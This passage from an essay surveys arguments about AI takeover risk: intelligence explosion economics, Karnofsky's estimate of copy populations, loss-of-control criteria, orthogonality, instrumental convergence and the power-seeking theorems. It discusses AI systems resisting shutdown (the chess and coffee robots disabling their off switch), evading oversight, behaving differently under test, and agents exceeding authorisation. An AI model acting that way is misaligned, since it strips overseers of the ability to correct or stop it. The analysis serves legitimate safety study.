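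Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, and the industry made up the difference with enormous amounts of labour and money. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, leaving even a better fisherman with only the harder ones.

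Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Chip factories take time to build, and the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The transistor count of the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in playing strength.

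The chess example is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the scale. Every additional 400 points of chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that an argument for an explosion on one measure of intelligence will fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Control depends on what a system can do against people, and a system can surpass the best human whether its score rises slowly or quickly.

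The objection about ideas is much stronger, and Thorstad uses it well against Chalmers. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so we can infer little from his example about the fiftieth generation of machines. But when research productivity falls, each unit of effort yields less, and progress need not slow if effort grows enough. Chips kept improving because effort grew. If AI systems can do research, effort may grow very fast, and the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than productivity falls. Economists have begun to estimate both rates.

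### The feedback loop in 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress in AI could become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Good treated a machine able to design better machines as sufficient for an intelligence explosion, but in the paper's models it isn't, because returns can diminish or an input can run short.

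The loop works through algorithms. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable for the same amount of computing, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Economists measure the strength of such links with elasticities. An elasticity of 2, for instance, means that a 1% rise in one thing produces a 2% rise in another. The acceleration sustains itself if

*return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1*

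Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a given level of capability requires) has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, which gives a return of about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and put the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5. The condition then holds if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive, since 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1.

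The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded.

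The comparison of 9% with 15% is sensitive to the estimates used, however. The paper includes an estimate by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. In the same formula, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But the fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers, would give only about 4% a point. These figures leave open whether the loop sustains itself, but they make an explosion already in progress look unlikely.

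The average since early 2025 may also understate the effect of the newest models, because the contribution of AI to research has been rising:

| Evidence on AI doing AI research | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|
| At Anthropic, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More code is not the same as more progress |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for its 2025 models | The company assessed its own models |
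| Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem | They rarely solve complex debugging problems |
| The share of OpenAI's research computing that went to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months | Faster progress could come from the extra spending |

Several things could weaken the loop. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and by one estimate experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024, with final training runs using the rest. AI may also help with only some parts of the work. A calculation that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls on the parts of the work that AI has not helped with.

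None of this would stop machines from exceeding people. The condition describes what would happen if other inputs stopped growing, but they are still growing. The computing used for training has increased four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Without an explosion, people would have more time to respond, which is important for any reply that relies on human correction.

### The case that it cannot be done

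In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Human intelligence, they say, is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system, and no one can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let a computer reproduce its behaviour.

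A complex system, in their sense, keeps changing, exchanges energy with its surroundings and responds differently in different contexts. Observations of its past are therefore not a representative sample of its future. Astronomers can use equations to predict an eclipse centuries ahead because the planets are much simpler, but nobody can write such equations for a conversation, where each remark can change what the next one means. They think machine learning has the same problem, because a trained system is also a mathematical model and is reliable only when new cases resemble its training examples.

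This is a better argument than the usual complaint that machines merely follow instructions, and the problem of unfamiliar cases is real. But it falls short of proving the claim in the title. An inexact model can still be very useful, as in weather forecasting. The conclusion also follows only if building an intelligent machine requires a model of human intelligence. Chalmers considered copying the brain to be one of several routes, and machine learning another. Developers of language models used machine learning instead of writing equations for conversation, and their systems now converse on almost any subject, including ones their users have just invented.

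Machines' results on research tasks also count against the strong form of the claim. A machine that outperforms an expert who has spent a full working week on an optimisation problem is doing more than repeating familiar cases. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that this ability is still narrow, and that human intelligence means coping with whatever turns up. Machines' poor results on complex debugging give that reply some support, but an impossibility proof has to cover all future systems, and these results are evidence only about present ones.

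Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion could be true without making people safe. Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion without using the word "intelligence". His version requires only a capacity that machines can use to increase that same capacity, such as programming, and a connection between it and some other capacity that people care about. A system could then fall short of human intelligence in many ways and still exceed people at hacking or weapons research. Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machines can have a will, but that claim concerns what machines would want, not what they could do.

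### The gorilla comparison

Chalmers lists the capacity "to take over the world" among those that might grow with programming ability. He calls it a substantive question whether the two go together. The usual argument that they do is a comparison with gorillas.

Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide about forests, hunting and conservation. Bostrom attributes this human power to a modest advantage in general intelligence, which led to language, technology and complex societies. The advantage compounded as each generation built on the last. If machines surpassed people in general intelligence, he argues, humanity's fate would depend on them, as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this "the gorilla problem".

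The comparison with gorillas shows that a species can lose control of its future to another without a war and without understanding what is happening. It also counters the idea that strength or numbers will protect us. But a single human in a forest does not rule the gorillas there. Human dominance took many thousands of years and required millions of people to cooperate, using tools and knowledge that no individual could have produced. Within human societies, too, the cleverest people are seldom in charge.

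People also start with advantages over machines that gorillas never had over people: they design the machines, supply their power and can inspect their internal workings. The comparison therefore supports the claim that people would probably lose control if machines gained an advantage in technology and organisation like the one people have over gorillas. It gives little reason to think that greater intelligence alone would be enough.

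### Karnofsky's arithmetic

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, assumes that machines are individually only as intelligent as humans and asks how many of them there could be.

Training an AI system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the computing resources used for training could then run many copies. Karnofsky estimates that they could run several hundred million copies for a year. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and a running copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year, dividing the training total by the yearly figure gives a little over 300 million copies.

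By Karnofsky's comparison, that many copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the American armed forces with their reserves, and perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. They would have no bodies, but they could pay or persuade people to act for them, and they could set up servers where nobody could easily interfere. Karnofsky thinks that if a population of that size with human skills set out to disempower humanity, humanity would have a serious problem even if none of the copies was a genius.

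The division is sound, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. Current systems often do better when they spend more computing on a problem, and if each copy needs a hundred times as much to work at human level, the population falls to about three million. But Karnofsky counts only the hardware used for one training run. If experiments use nine times as much computing as final training runs, as the estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests, a company has far more hardware than that.

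More basically, large numbers do not guarantee power either. Several billion people already have human-level intelligence, and most of them control very little. The copies would have to act together before their owners noticed, whereas large human populations usually divide. Karnofsky can answer that copies of a single system might coordinate much more easily than people do. Whether they would want to act against people is a separate question.

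Thorstad makes a similar objection to arguments like Carlsmith's, which rely on ordinary means such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons rather than godlike intelligence. He thinks their proponents still have to show how these means would together cause an existential catastrophe, and points out that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not cause one. It is fair to ask this of anyone who predicts extinction, but the objection is weaker against a prediction of domination, since a government can control a population without being able to destroy it.

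### Capability and power

The distinction between capability and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more power than people had ten thousand years ago, with nearly the same brains, because they have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool that people can use. They expect humans to have capable AI systems too, so they reject the picture of a superintelligence competing with unaided humans.

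The essay describes two steps from greater capability to disaster. An AI system must first turn its capability into power, then use that power against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who fear superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and put their hopes in giving the machine good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from acquiring much power. For example, an AI system that plans a company's payments need not have permission to send them. Engineers already limit what ordinary software may do, monitor it and design it to fail safely.

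They also expect change to be slow. A laboratory can produce a new method quickly, but companies must then build products, and other organisations must learn to use them and reorganise their work. Factories took decades to do this after electricity arrived. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

The case for this view is strong, because much of what we call power is other people's cooperation. Money in an account is useful because banks and courts recognise it. A president's orders matter because officials carry them out. An AI system generally cannot own property or hold office, and it runs on chips in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs. The people around those buildings have power over it even if they know nothing about computing. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition caused at least 20 American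 data centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

But capability can sometimes lead to power. Software enforces permissions, so a system that is very good at finding software flaws may be able to get around them. Legal obstacles may not hold either, because people routinely act for others under their own names, and a machine with money could hire someone to sign a lease. AI could also gain control if institutions lend it their power because it is useful.

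Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is about time. If capability rises gradually and most people have access to it, defenders can use the same systems as attackers, and people can learn from each failure before the next. An acceleration in AI progress would weaken both assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small technical lead could grow into a large one, giving a single company or government capabilities far beyond anyone else's. In that case, greater machine intelligence would bring control to whoever owned the machines, at least for as long as the owners could control them. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration would probably come earlier in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, than in messier ones. Politics and war are among the messiest, but hacking is much closer to programming and so might be affected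 sooner.

### What loss of control would require

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than thirty countries, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. To cause this, a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long plans without help, and keep people from taking effective countermeasures. Skills such as deception, hacking, persuasion and recognising when it is being tested would help.

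The experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were showing early signs of some of them and getting better at working on their own. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often than before. A model that behaves differently under test may have abilities that testers don't find, which makes it harder to rely on the judgement that current systems lack these capabilities. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

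The report appeared in February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and before the incidents later that year in which AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. The results on research tasks suggest that systems have since improved most at long, self-directed work. A lasting loss of control would depend on a system being able to keep itself running for months while governments, companies and other AI systems tried to stop it, and the results provide much less evidence about that ability.

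## Would a machine seek control?

A machine able to take control would also need a reason to try. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel argued about this in the journal *Science* in 1960. Much of the later debate is about a point that Samuel conceded in passing.

### Wiener and Samuel

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejects the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it. Its main evidence is a program that played checkers. The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the pieces gained and the freedom to move them. From time to time it stopped playing and adjusted the weights to fit the past games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer, using tactics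 that nobody had foreseen.

Wiener worried more about a machine's speed than about what it would want. He wrote that people may be able to understand anything a machine does, but perhaps only long after it has finished. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because his body does not tell him his position. In the same way, people can have a working switch and not know, "until too late, when to turn it off". The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games might win on points and destroy the country it was fighting for. Wiener advised making sure, before starting any machine too fast to interrupt, that its purpose is the one "we really desire".

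He also thought that people wanted machines to be both intelligent enough to be useful and completely obedient, as slaveholders had wanted their slaves to be, and that these qualities were incompatible. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman owner.

Samuel had written IBM's checkers program, so he knew the example well. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives extracts from his reply, which *Science* published that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's intentions or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

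Four years later Samuel explained his position to *Fortune* magazine, in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). He expected programs to rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But he argued that someone would have to show the machine how, which takes more understanding than the machine has, so people would stay in control. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of its makers. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He also argued that engineers could get closer to such a machine only by understanding thought better, and that their control would grow with their understanding.

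Samuel never changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he described Wiener's later concern as almost a "paranoid obsession" and Wiener's fears as largely unjustified. Computers had done a great deal of good by then, but they followed instructions that people had written and could read. Samuel's guarantee of control depended on understanding coming first, and developers train neural networks without that understanding.

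Samuel's reply also doesn't address most of what worried Wiener. The bottle factory ruins its owner by carrying out exactly the purpose he gave it, and it needs no will to do so. Samuel also allows that a machine can have subsidiary intentions, derived by rule from the ones people gave it. It might then have some that nobody thought of, which could include resisting a person who wants to switch it off.

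### The argument from evolution

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, restated Samuel's reply in biological terms. They argue that intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and that it does not determine the goal. People associate intelligence with dominance, they say, because the two were linked in human evolution. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance and reproduce, so natural selection favoured both. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct.

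Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species fight over access to females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

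The psychologist Steven Pinker has also argued, since *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), that intelligence does not imply a desire to dominate. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he compares the fear of a robot uprising to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He argues that an artificial system could as easily resemble the shmoos, clever creatures in an old comic strip that happily barbecue themselves for people to eat.

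This is a good answer to films in which a computer decides to rule as soon as it becomes intelligent enough. The animals are evidence that intelligence and the urge to dominate need not occur together. But the argument covers only one possible source of power-seeking, an instinct, and it depends on natural selection not acting on machines.

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) considers what would happen if a machine did not seek control. Bacteria want nothing, yet they become resistant to antibiotics because the ones that survive treatment multiply. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox. If AI systems made varied copies of themselves, and some copies were better at avoiding deletion, those copies would become more common even if no engineer or AI system had intended it.

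*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper responding to Zador and LeCun's argument, says this depends on who does the selecting. Wolves became dogs because people chose which animals could breed. AI developers likewise choose which models to keep, and can choose obedient ones. The danger would be serious if systems began to reproduce without human supervision. That seems right, though companies also select for traits other than obedience if those keep customers paying.

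### Any intelligence, any goal

Zador, LeCun and Pinker all separate intelligence from goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, agrees but draws a much less comforting conclusion. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares this to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. It also suggests replacing the word "intelligence" with something narrower, such as efficiency at achieving goals, whatever they are. A system could then be extremely efficient even if its only goal were to count grains of sand.

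If the thesis is true, intelligence alone makes a machine neither hostile nor kind, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2006. Pinker uses only the point about hostility. He discusses machines with badly chosen goals, such as one that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, and calls these scenarios "self-refuting". He argues that such a brilliant machine would understand what people had meant, because interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence. The answer to Hibbard's objection about the smiley faces also applies here, since Pinker himself separates intelligence from goals.

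Pinker's better objection is that no sensible engineer would give such a machine control of anything important without testing it. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he adds that pessimists underrate the norms and institutions that keep technology serving human purposes. However, both arguments are about whether a machine would have the opportunity to take control, so they don't show whether it would want to.

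Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis with caveats. One exception is that a very simple system cannot have a goal too complicated for it to represent. Some philosophers also believe that a sufficiently rational agent would discover moral truths and be moved by them, in which case the most intelligent machines could not have just any goal. The thesis also concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The danger depends on which combinations developers are likely to produce, and these may be a small share of the possible ones.

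### The chess robot and the coffee robot

A machine could have a reason to resist shutdown even if its goal had nothing to do with survival. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. Omohundro argues that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His later *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues more briefly that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off.

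The reasoning is a calculation of expected utility. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the robot a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) that counts only the games it wins against good players. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 games if it stays on, and there is a 10% chance that someone will unplug it before it starts. If it does nothing, it can expect 900 wins. If blocking the plug removes the danger but takes the time needed to win 20 games, it can expect 980, so it blocks the plug even though it has no fear or instinct to survive. If the chance of being unplugged were 1%, it could expect 990 wins by doing nothing, so it would leave the plug alone.

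Bostrom generalizes this argument in his instrumental convergence thesis. His examples of intermediate goals that help with nearly any final goal include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. People could easily be in the way of any of these, since they control the switch and most of the resources.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, still argues this way. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), when a reporter asked him whether a chatbot had a survival instinct, he replied that any intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals would realise that it needed to survive. The reporter was sceptical about his example, a test in which researchers had instructed the chatbot to pursue one aim at all costs. Samuel might also have objected that the chatbot's behaviour came from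 its instructions. But nobody had told the chatbot that its aim was to survive, so the example also fits what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions".

The best-known version is in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), where a robot with the goal of fetching coffee cannot fetch it if it is dead. LeCun and Russell argued about this on Facebook soon after *Don't Fear the Terminator* appeared. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for getting coffee, and a person has a small chance of switching it off. The robot also has a button that disables the person, and its best plan for getting coffee includes pressing it. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine a single open-ended objective with no safeguards, or with no way to add them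 if something went wrong.

Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* similarly objects that the thesis treats machines too much like evolved organisms. It argues that a properly designed AI system has conditional goals that someone outside it controls.

LeCun is right that a limited task gives a robot only a limited reason to resist being switched off, but anyone who needs to stop it will probably need to do so while it is still fetching the coffee and still has that reason. Omohundro said that the drives appear unless engineers counteract them, and LeCun expects engineers to do so. Both can accept Russell's toy problem, but they disagree about whether corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, is easy to build in, and about how much harm would occur before engineers noticed that they had left it out.

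### A theorem about keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, using examples. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something similar mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model the world as a set of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and the optimal policy is the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time.

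In a simple example, an agent cares only about where it ends up. It can either shut down permanently or go to a junction, from which it can move to any one of three other permanent end states. The optimal policy is to shut down if shutdown is the best of the four end states, and otherwise to go to the junction. If each of the four is equally likely to be the best, the optimal policy avoids shutdown three times in four.

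Counting gives the same answer. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and shutdown receives the 4 in only 6 of them. Turner and colleagues use this kind of shuffling in their proof, which lets them say that the policy avoids shutdown for "most" reward functions without claiming to know how likely each one is.

In the technical sense used here, the "power" of a state is, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible goals. It does not require authority over anyone else. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent at shutdown can expect 0.5, while an agent at the junction can expect 0.75, the average value of the best of three rewards. The junction therefore has more power.

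The theorem assumes that the agent knows the whole environment, which has a finite number of states, and acts perfectly. The choice that keeps more options open must contain something like a copy of what the other choice offers, so that shuffling the rewards makes sense. The agent must also care enough about the distant future, and the possible goals must not favour shutdown from the start. The table applies these last two conditions to the small case, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 unless otherwise stated.

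| Version of the small case | How often the optimal policy avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| Three other end states | 75% |
| Ninety-nine other end states | 99% |
| Three others, one step further away, for an agent that halves the value of each later step | 37.5% |
| Three others, but the goal gives shutdown a fixed reward of 0.9 | 27% |

The impatient agent usually chooses shutdown. The best of the three other states is worth 0.75 on average, and the delay halves this to 0.375. The reward for shutdown is below 0.375 only 37.5% of the time. In the last row, all three rewards are below 0.9 in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

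Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent acts perfectly, since real systems do not. They require only that the agent be "retargetable", meaning that changing some setting, such as its goal, would send it to different outcomes. Suppose an agent makes mistakes and picks the best end state only 40% of the time, the next best 30%, then 20% and 10%. Averaged over all 24 possible rankings of the four end states, it still ends up at shutdown only a quarter of the time. The result does not cover a machine that stops whenever someone tells it to, whatever its other goals, because changing those goals would not change what it does.

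In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár address another weakness, that training does not produce goals at random. They assume that an agent has learned one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training, then put it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training does little to determine rewards in states the agent has never met, so the goals that fit still differ about those states, and for most of these goals the agent does better by carrying on. If training did determine how good shutdown is, as in the last row of the table, the agent could do better by shutting down for most of them.

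### What the theorems leave out

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence by supposing that an agent's desires are random and using decision theory to work out which choices it is then more likely to make. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results give at best weak support to the case for catastrophe.

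An agent with random desires would tend to avoid chance, but the effect can be small. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and that its value for each outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The coin toss is worth the average of two values, so it is less likely than a single outcome to be extremely good. It is the best option about 30% of the time, against 35% for each of the others. This bias is real but too small to predict the agent's choice with any confidence. It also counts against trying to seize power from people, because the attempt is a gamble that might fail.

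In Turner's small case, the effect is a bias towards having more choices, and this bias can be large. Its size depends on how many end states lie on each side and on whether the agent's goal distinguishes between them. If the agent values A, B and C equally, they amount to a single option, and shutdown is as likely to be best as not.

Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems. As in his earlier criticism of the argument for an intelligence explosion, he asks whether a formal result supports the alarming claim that people attach to it. The theorems show that agents with many different goals would keep their options open, which falls well short of showing that they would disempower humanity. A student who chooses a general degree over a narrow one also gains power in Turner's sense. To conclude that a machine would seek domination,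 one must also show that controlling people would open up more options than living among them, that the machine could manage it, and that the attempt would be worth the risk.

Counting possible goals is also a doubtful guide to the goals that training produces. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope point out in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same method would predict that neural networks cannot learn anything useful. Most of the ways a large network could fit its training examples would give nonsense on new ones. Yet trained networks usually do well on new examples, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. Turner has since argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training a system with rewards does not generally make it an agent that aims at reward.

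These objections do not affect Russell's toy problem, which does not depend on counting possible goals. If a machine plans ahead, has a goal that it can achieve only while running, and gives no weight to people's authority to stop it, it has a reason to prevent them from stopping it. The theorems add that this reason does not depend on any particular goal, provided the goal does not favour shutdown. They do not establish how strong the reason would be in a real system, because that depends on the system's other learned preferences and on what it would lose by resisting. Nor do they establish whether developers will build such systems. That question requires an argument about training.

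### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares make such an argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. In 2006 Yudkowsky hoped that engineers would deliberately choose a safe design. He and Soares now argue that nobody can do that with present methods, because developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them.

The book's argument goes roughly as follows. Training rewards a system for succeeding at difficult tasks. Systems that keep working towards a result and find ways round obstacles succeed more often, so training will produce systems that behave as if they want things. But training selects for behaviour that scores well, and many different wants would produce that behaviour, so which of them a system ends up with is largely an accident. Once the system is powerful enough to have options it never had in training, its wants will diverge from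 its developers' intentions.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors only to pass on their genes. It gave them a taste for sugar and fat and a desire for sex, which served that end at the time. Their descendants invented ice cream, calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. People who know what evolution selected them for do not feel obliged to pursue it. In the same way, a superintelligence might understand exactly what its developers wanted and have no interest in providing it.

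The final steps of the argument rely on instrumental convergence again. Whatever its goal, the system could probably achieve more of it with more energy and matter. People use both, and they might try to switch the system off or build a rival. In the book's argument, the system could kill people without hating them, as builders kill ants on a building site. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die, and they call for an international halt.

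Critics have been most effective in attacking the argument's comparison with evolution. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a review of the book, objected that developers have much more control over training than evolution had over us. Developers can look inside a model, test how it behaves in artificial situations, and start again if they dislike the result. Evolution favoured traits only through their effect on the number of offspring, with no way to test in advance how people would behave with contraception. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them care about it directly. A language model already has detailed concepts of honesty, harm and what its users want, and training can work on those.

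MacAskill also questions the step from imperfect goals to catastrophe. A system's goals could differ from what its developers intended and still leave room for people. Even evolution, a crude form of training, produced much of what it selected for, since most parents love their children. A system that sought limited amounts of several things, or that avoided risk, might well choose a safe arrangement with people over a war it could lose. The book's conclusion follows much more easily for a system that seeks as much as possible of one thing, and it is not obvious that training produces such systems.

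Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case that good behaviour in training does not rule out a system that would seek control. Developers can reward only the behaviour they observe, so a system that behaves well because it has good goals earns the same reward as one that behaves well because it expects to be corrected otherwise. More testing helps only if the tests can distinguish between these systems, which becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests. Looking inside the network would help more, and researchers have made some progress, but nobody can yet identify a model's goals and be confident that the list is complete. Developers also cannot rehearse the situation that matters most, in which a system really could overpower them.

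Those who predict that everyone dies have a weaker case about how bad the result would be. Their argument gives good reason to think that a trained system's goals will differ somewhat from the intended ones, and that nobody will know exactly how. But their prediction also requires nearly all of those possible differences to be fatal. This claim again relies on counting possible goals, and it has the same weakness as the other counts, because training might make harmless differences far more common than fatal ones. Developers don't know whether training does this, however, and a company that releases a powerful system is relying on it.

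## Losing control without a takeover

Machines could also end up in charge without any of them seeking control, if people hand over their work and decisions a little at a time. The best-known early statement of this idea is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski that Joy quoted in his 2000 *Wired* article.

### The Kaczynski passage

Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people. He expected people to lose control gradually, without deliberately giving up power or having machines seize it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions that kept society running were too complex for any human to make. By then people could not turn the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

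Joy found the passage in a book by Kurzweil, where Kaczynski is named as the author only on the next page. Kaczynski was the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One bomb seriously injured Joy's friend David Gelernter. Joy called the crimes murderous and criminally insane, and felt that he could easily have been the next target. But he saw "some merit in the reasoning" and didn't think the crimes refuted it. The passage described the unintended effects of changing a complex system, a problem engineers know well. For example, attempts to wipe out malarial mosquitoes with the insecticide DDT had produced mosquitoes resistant to it.

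According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, seized on the quotation, although Joy was mainly worried about technology that copies itself. Joy also took the disturbing passages he had collected to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who replied that the changes involved in merging with robots would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is reassuring only if the changes are good, since people who have got used to losing control are unlikely to try to regain it.

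### Why institutions serve people

Kaczynski asserted that people would drift into dependence but said little about why their institutions would fail them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work and thought.

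Thousands of strangers grow, ship and brew a person's coffee because she can pay for it, and she can pay mainly because other people pay for her work. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions might lose to one that let AI make them, so even reluctant managers would have to do the same. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages would not prove that all was well.

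Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. This limited how harmful it could become. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

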